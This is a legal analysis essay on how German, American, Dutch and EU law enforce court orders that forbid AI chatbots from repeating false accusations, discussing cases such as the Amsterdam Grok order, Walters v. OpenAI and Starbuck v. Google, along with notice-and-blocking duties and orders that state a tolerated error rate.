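German law excuses people from obligations that nobody could perform. But German courts decide separately whether to prohibit a statement and whether to punish someone for repeating it. The Munich court's order against Google did not depend on whether the company was at fault. Fault matters when a court enforces the order under section 890 of the German Code of Civil Procedure. The person whom the order protects has to prove a breach, and the court can fine the company only if the people responsible for running it acted intentionally or negligently. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 1966 that these fines require fault, because they are partly a punishment and the constitution does not allow punishment without fault.

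The standard is still demanding, because a company under such an order must take whatever steps it reasonably can to prevent a breach. If the developer put a filter on its website but forgot its voice app, a court would probably fine it. It might not be fined for missing one unforeseen wording if it had tested a classifier on tens of thousands of accusations, given the model a document about the two women, and repaired every reported gap within hours. German courts have not yet settled the harder question of whether an AI company is negligent simply because it keeps a chatbot running when it knows the accusation will occasionally reappear.

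American courts treat disobeying an order as contempt. Civil contempt is meant to make a party comply or to compensate the other side. The complainant must show by clear and convincing evidence that the company violated a clear order. The Supreme Court held in McComb v. Jacksonville Paper Co. (1949) that a party can be in civil contempt even if it did not intend to violate the order.

A developer can guarantee effort, and several federal appeals courts decline to find contempt if the party made diligent and reasonable attempts to comply. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, recognises "substantial compliance", under which a few technical violations are not contempt if the party took every reasonable step. A developer would struggle to call an accusation of fraud a technical violation when the order forbids exactly that accusation, but its argument would be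 stronger if only one answer in a million had made it. In Taggart v. Lorenzen (2019), the Supreme Court held that civil contempt is inappropriate where there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the order prohibited the conduct. That would help a developer whose model had only hinted at the claim or given an ambiguous summary.

The law review article *Anti-Libel Injunctions* says that an order not to repeat a specified libel is backed by the threat of prosecution for criminal contempt. A prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the party disobeyed wilfully. If a developer had tried hard to correct its model and the model unexpectedly repeated the libel, a prosecutor could rarely prove that.

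American law also recognises impossibility as a defence. Under United States v. Rylander (1983), a party can avoid civil contempt by showing that it is presently unable to comply, but it has to produce the evidence. A developer could show that no filter catches every wording, though that might not be enough, because filtering is only one way to obey the order.

### What a company can switch off

The developer could prevent most of the accusations by having the chatbot decline every question about either Nora Pellworth, and all of them by withdrawing the chatbot or limiting it to approved texts. A court could therefore reasonably reply that compliance is possible, though expensive.

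The developer's argument therefore depends mainly on the word "useful." The second premise is false without that word, and including it makes the dispute about how much of a lawful service a court may sacrifice to prevent one false statement.

Courts do sometimes let a business continue a harmful activity if it compensates the people harmed. In Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co. (1970), neighbours of a cement plant in New York proved that its dust and vibration were damaging their property. Closing the plant would have cost far more than the damage, so the state's highest court let it keep operating if it paid them permanent compensation. A developer could offer the architect a similar arrangement. But damage to her reputation is harder to value in money than damage to land, and she may never learn which clients read the accusation and hired somebody else.

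### The Amsterdam order against Grok

A Dutch court considered the impossibility argument in the Grok case, which concerned images, not text. According to the judgment, Rechtbank Amsterdam (2026), users of X could edit pictures with Grok from about 29 December 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced some three million sexualised images over the following days. X announced restrictions in January. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, thought the restrictions were not working, and on 4 February it demanded that the companies stop.

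The companies' lawyers replied on 6 March that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted intimate images of real people without consent. On 9 March, the day the two sides met, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real person, and Grok, without checking for consent, produced a video that placed the person in a sexual context.

The companies answered that they had repeated Offlimits' prompts and that Grok had refused. The court rightly found this insufficient. Grok could have complied the first time and refused the second, since the same prompt can produce different outputs and xAI could have changed its filters in between. The companies also admitted that they had not tested prompts mentioning minors' ages, because such prompts are forbidden. The court thought this hard to reconcile with their insistence that Grok could not produce sexual images of children.

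xAI also argued that a guarantee of 100% compliance was technically impossible. The court pointed out that this contradicted the same assurance. It then prohibited xAI from generating or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their consent, along with material that counts as child pornography under Dutch law. xAI must pay €100,000 for each day or part of a day on which it breaches the order, up to €10 million, so it would reach the limit after 100 days. If the companies really made such output impossible, as they said they had, they would pay nothing.

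That reply works well against a company that claims to have already solved the problem, but less well as a general answer, because the court never decided whether a perfect safeguard could exist. A developer who told the court, "We miss one accusation in 20,000, and this is how we measured it" would have presented the difficulty more honestly, and the court could not have used the developer's assurances against it.

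Under article 611d of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure, the court that imposed a penalty can cancel, suspend or reduce it if it is impossible for the developer to comply. The Benelux Court of Justice, which interprets this rule, treats compliance as impossible if it would be unreasonable to expect more effort and care than the party has shown. In practice this is close to the German and American standards, although the company has to go back to court to request the change.

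xAI argued as well that users make the images and that Grok is only their tool. The court replied that it could issue a prohibition without deciding whether xAI was liable for the images, because xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent them. It also barred X from offering Grok on the platform for as long as Grok breaches the ban on undressing people, so withdrawal of the feature is part of the order itself. Offlimits (2026) takes this further. It argues that xAI must remove the function everywhere, since Grok does not check where the people in the pictures live.

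The proceedings were for urgent relief. The judgment is enforceable immediately but is not a final finding of liability (PPC Land, 2026).

### What silence would cost

xAI can remove a function that undresses people and still have a useful image generator. The architect's developer has no equivalent function to remove. The same ability to write about people and court cases produces the false accusation against her, the correction that clears her, and the true report of the other woman's crime.

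If a developer is fined for every accusation but not for unnecessary refusals, its cheapest option is to stop the model from answering questions that contain the name, as ChatGPT did for "David Mayer". Users would then lose accurate information about both women. Neither the users nor the other woman took part in the case, so nobody in court may have had a reason to speak for them. Even the architect could be worse off, because a client who has heard the rumour elsewhere would get no denial from the model.

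Eugene Volokh expects the threat of damages to have a similar effect. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he predicts that companies will limit output that mentions real people, and that users will lose accurate information about them. He also expects this to favour rich companies over new competitors, which may be unable to afford insurance or the best lawyers. He does not think these drawbacks clearly outweigh the case for liability, since other industries face them too.

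A developer can obey an absolute order, but perhaps only by suppressing true statements that no court has any reason to prohibit. This is a much better objection to the order than impossibility. Its strength depends on the error rates of the available tools. The court is not forcing the developer to choose silence if a gate can stop nearly all the accusations while blocking one permitted answer in a thousand, but it may be if the gate has to block half of all answers about the other woman's trial.

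The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a similar conflict in a copyright case, UPC Telekabel Wien (C-314/12, 2014). An Austrian court had ordered an internet provider to block access to a website full of pirated films but had not specified how, and the provider faced penalties if customers could still reach the site. The Court of Justice accepted this kind of order because the provider could avoid the penalties by showing that it had taken all reasonable measures. The measures had to make access at least difficult and seriously discourage people from trying, but they did not have to stop every visitor. They also could not unnecessarily deprive users of lawful information, and users had to be able to challenge them in court if they did.

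An AI developer might receive less leniency than an internet provider, because a provider only carries other people's material, while the Munich court treated AI Overviews as Google's own statements. But the internet provider's case shows that one court order can prohibit an outcome, excuse unavoidable failures and protect lawful information.

### What the company knew

A developer cannot block a particular accusation before anyone knows it exists. Once the architect has reported it, the general unpredictability of models becomes a weaker excuse. Two American cases show how much such notice can matter.

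In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters had not warned the company about the false embezzlement claim before ChatGPT gave it to the journalist. He lost on three grounds in May 2025. The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning for its reader. Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the journalist knew about hallucinations, had seen OpenAI's disclaimers, and found within 90 minutes that the claim was false.

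The second ground was that Walters had not proved fault. He had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, and as a public figure he had to prove more than that. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), he needed clear and convincing evidence of "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statements were false or was aware that they probably were. Walters pointed out that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool and knew that it sometimes invented things, but the court wanted evidence that someone at the company had a way of knowing that this output would probably be false. The third ground was that he had not shown any recoverable damage.

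An earlier complaint would have made much difference only to the second ground. If OpenAI had received a letter identifying the accusation and proving it false, and ChatGPT had then repeated it, Walters could have argued that the company knew it was false. He would still have had to show that a reader could reasonably have believed it.

Robby Starbuck is now making that argument against Google. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss his case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Starbuck says Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His complaint lists 22 later statements by Google's AI products, the first from 14 August. They include invented accusations of sexual assault, an invented criminal record and a story that he had shot a man in the leg. On four days, the products allegedly placed him at the 2021 attack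 on the Capitol.

Google argued that the complaint did not say what was in the letters, and that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. The judge rejected both arguments at this stage because the letters may have identified the same false statements and reached the people responsible, who may then have done nothing. She said Walters's case was different because it ended after the parties had exchanged evidence, including expert testimony about ChatGPT that he did not rebut.

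The ruling means that repetition after notice can support a claim of actual malice, but it did not establish that Google had actual malice. Under Delaware's test, a claim survives dismissal if success is possible, and the judge had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true. Some of them are weak. For example, he says that 2,843,917 people saw false statements about him, but that figure came from Google's own chatbot and may also be false.

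The architect would probably count as a private figure, so in most American states she would need to prove only negligence. Written notice would help her do that too, since it is easier to show that a company was careless about an accusation if it had been told about it.

### A duty to block after notice

Volokh applies this reasoning in what he calls a notice-and-blocking model, which includes a table of forbidden assertions and gives companies a practical duty to act on complaints. The Volokh Conspiracy compares an AI company to a bookshop, which can be liable for a libellous book if it keeps selling it after learning what it contains. A company that ignored the architect's letter would also resemble a newspaper that refused to listen to tapes contradicting its story. In Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton (1989), the Supreme Court treated such deliberate avoidance as evidence of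 actual malice.

Volokh would make the company prove that blocking is infeasible. He doubts that a firm whose model does well on the bar exam could convince a court that the model cannot recognise a name in a sentence about embezzlement. The comparison is a little weak, because passing an exam once is easier than recognising every paraphrase in a million answers. But he would require only reasonable steps, so the company would not have to recognise every paraphrase.

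He also limits the duty. If a credible source made the allegation and the person disputes it, he is inclined not to make the AI company investigate. This limit could hurt the architect, because a company employee who searched for her name would find the other woman's conviction and might conclude that the complaint was false. Her notice should therefore include evidence that distinguishes the two women, such as their dates of birth and the court record that identifies the defendant.

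American courts have not adopted notice-and-blocking as a general rule, and the law that might support it has gaps. Volokh (2021), in *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels*, found that courts had not settled whether a writer must remove an online article after learning that it contains a defamatory error. The case for liability is arguably stronger when a chatbot generates the accusation again, because each new answer is a new publication made after the warning.

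### Orders that state an error rate

Amer and colleagues propose that a rule no guard can enforce exactly should specify which errors it tolerates, at what rate, under what kind of use and against what kind of attacker. It should also name who reviews the mistakes. Their advice suits any rule that software will enforce imperfectly.

For the architect, such an order might contain these terms:

- Among answers to ordinary questions about either woman, fewer than one in 10,000 may assert the target claim.
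- The system may withhold no more than 1% of permitted answers about either woman.
- Five testers with a stated budget and 100 hours each must fail to find a prompt that produces the claim reliably.
- The developer must repeat the tests for each new model and report the results to an independent expert.

The second term would penalise overblocking, which an absolute prohibition does not do. The third would have to specify the testers' tools, because automated attacks can now find gaps faster than people can.

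A test may not settle whether the developer has breached the first term. Suppose the expert puts 30,000 suitable questions to the chatbot. If none of the answers asserts the claim, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about one in 10,000, which supports the developer. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the expert would expect three failures and would see seven or more only about 3% of the time. Seven or more failures would therefore be good evidence of a breach. One to six would prove neither compliance nor breach at that level of confidence, so the order would have to specify which side wins in that range or require a larger test.

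An order of this kind also seems to permit a few false accusations. The court could avoid that by using the rate only to decide whether the developer pays a penalty, and leaving the architect free to claim damages for any accusation that harmed her. No court appears to have written such an order against an AI company, and judges may be reluctant to specify how much libel is tolerable. But any filter that lets the chatbot discuss both women will miss some accusations, whether or not the order states a rate.

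### Four forms of order compared

| Form of order | What it requires | What can meet it | How someone proves a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute prohibition | The claim never appears again in any wording | Only withdrawal or approved texts for certain; a good gate most of the time | One recorded answer, after which the court considers fault or effort |
| Notice-and-blocking | Reasonable steps against a known claim, soon after the complaint | A classifier gate, a correcting document and checks before release | The notice, later repetitions and evidence of what the company did |
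| Tolerated error rate | Failures below a stated rate, in stated use and against stated attackers | A gate with measured miss and false alarm rates | An independent test of a suitable sample |
| No answers about a name | The system declines whenever the name appears | A filter on questions and answers | Any substantive answer that contains the name |

The last order is the easiest to enforce, but it is the worst for everyone who wants information, and it still does not prevent accusations that do not name the architect.

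An absolute prohibition and a notice-and-blocking duty may lead to similar results if courts punish only careless breaches. They differ mainly in what the architect must show first. Under an absolute prohibition, she produces one screenshot and the developer has to explain itself. Under a duty to take reasonable steps, she needs evidence about the company's internal work, which she may get only through a lawsuit. This is a good reason for her to prefer the prohibition, provided that the court expressly protects denials and reports about the other woman. It would also be fairer to the developer to state in advance what counts as reasonable effort, including how quickly it must respond to a report.

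A court can also order particular safeguards instead of a result. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Labour politician Jess Asato asked the English High Court in July 2026 to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, after it produced sexualised images of her. An expert can check whether a company has installed a safeguard without waiting for it to fail. But a safeguard chosen for this year's model may be useless for the next one, and the company would still be complying with the order if the images came back.

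### Correction and erasure under data protection law

People in the European Union can also seek a remedy without proving defamation. Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a right to have their inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay. Article 17 gives them a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, such as when a company has processed it unlawfully. The right to erasure has an exception for freedom of expression and information. National regulators can order either remedy, and can also limit or ban the processing.

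The accuracy principle in Article 5 of the regulation requires companies to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. Article 16, which contains the right to correction, does not repeat the words "reasonable step", so one could argue that this right is absolute even if the general duty is not.

On 30 March 2023, the Italian data protection authority temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. To lift the ban, the authority required, among other things, a way for people to have false statements corrected, or erased if correction was technically unfeasible. OpenAI introduced an erasure procedure and told the authority that it could not yet correct inaccuracies. The authority accepted erasure instead, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

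European regulators have since taken a stricter line in principle. A task force of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates them, wrote in May 2024 that companies cannot excuse a failure to comply with the GDPR by saying that compliance is technically impossible. It also said that warning about unreliable answers is not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. These views were preliminary, and its report contained no order to correct a model.

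Regulators also disagree about whether a model contains personal data to correct. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so a person's rights apply to the system's inputs and outputs, not to the model. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious that December, saying that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. On Hamburg's view, a developer could comply by ensuring that its answers about the architect are correct. If her rights also covered the model, she could ask for changes to the weights, as Arve Hjalmar Holmen has done in the complaint now pending with the Irish regulator.

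Correction would suit her better than erasure, because erasure could remove the facts that distinguish her from the other woman. A correction would require the system to state, when someone asks, that she has no conviction. The Amsterdam court relied on the GDPR to forbid undressing images, which shows that judges can also use the regulation to prevent future output. However, that case depended on consent, and the court did not have to decide how accurate a chatbot's statements about a person must be.
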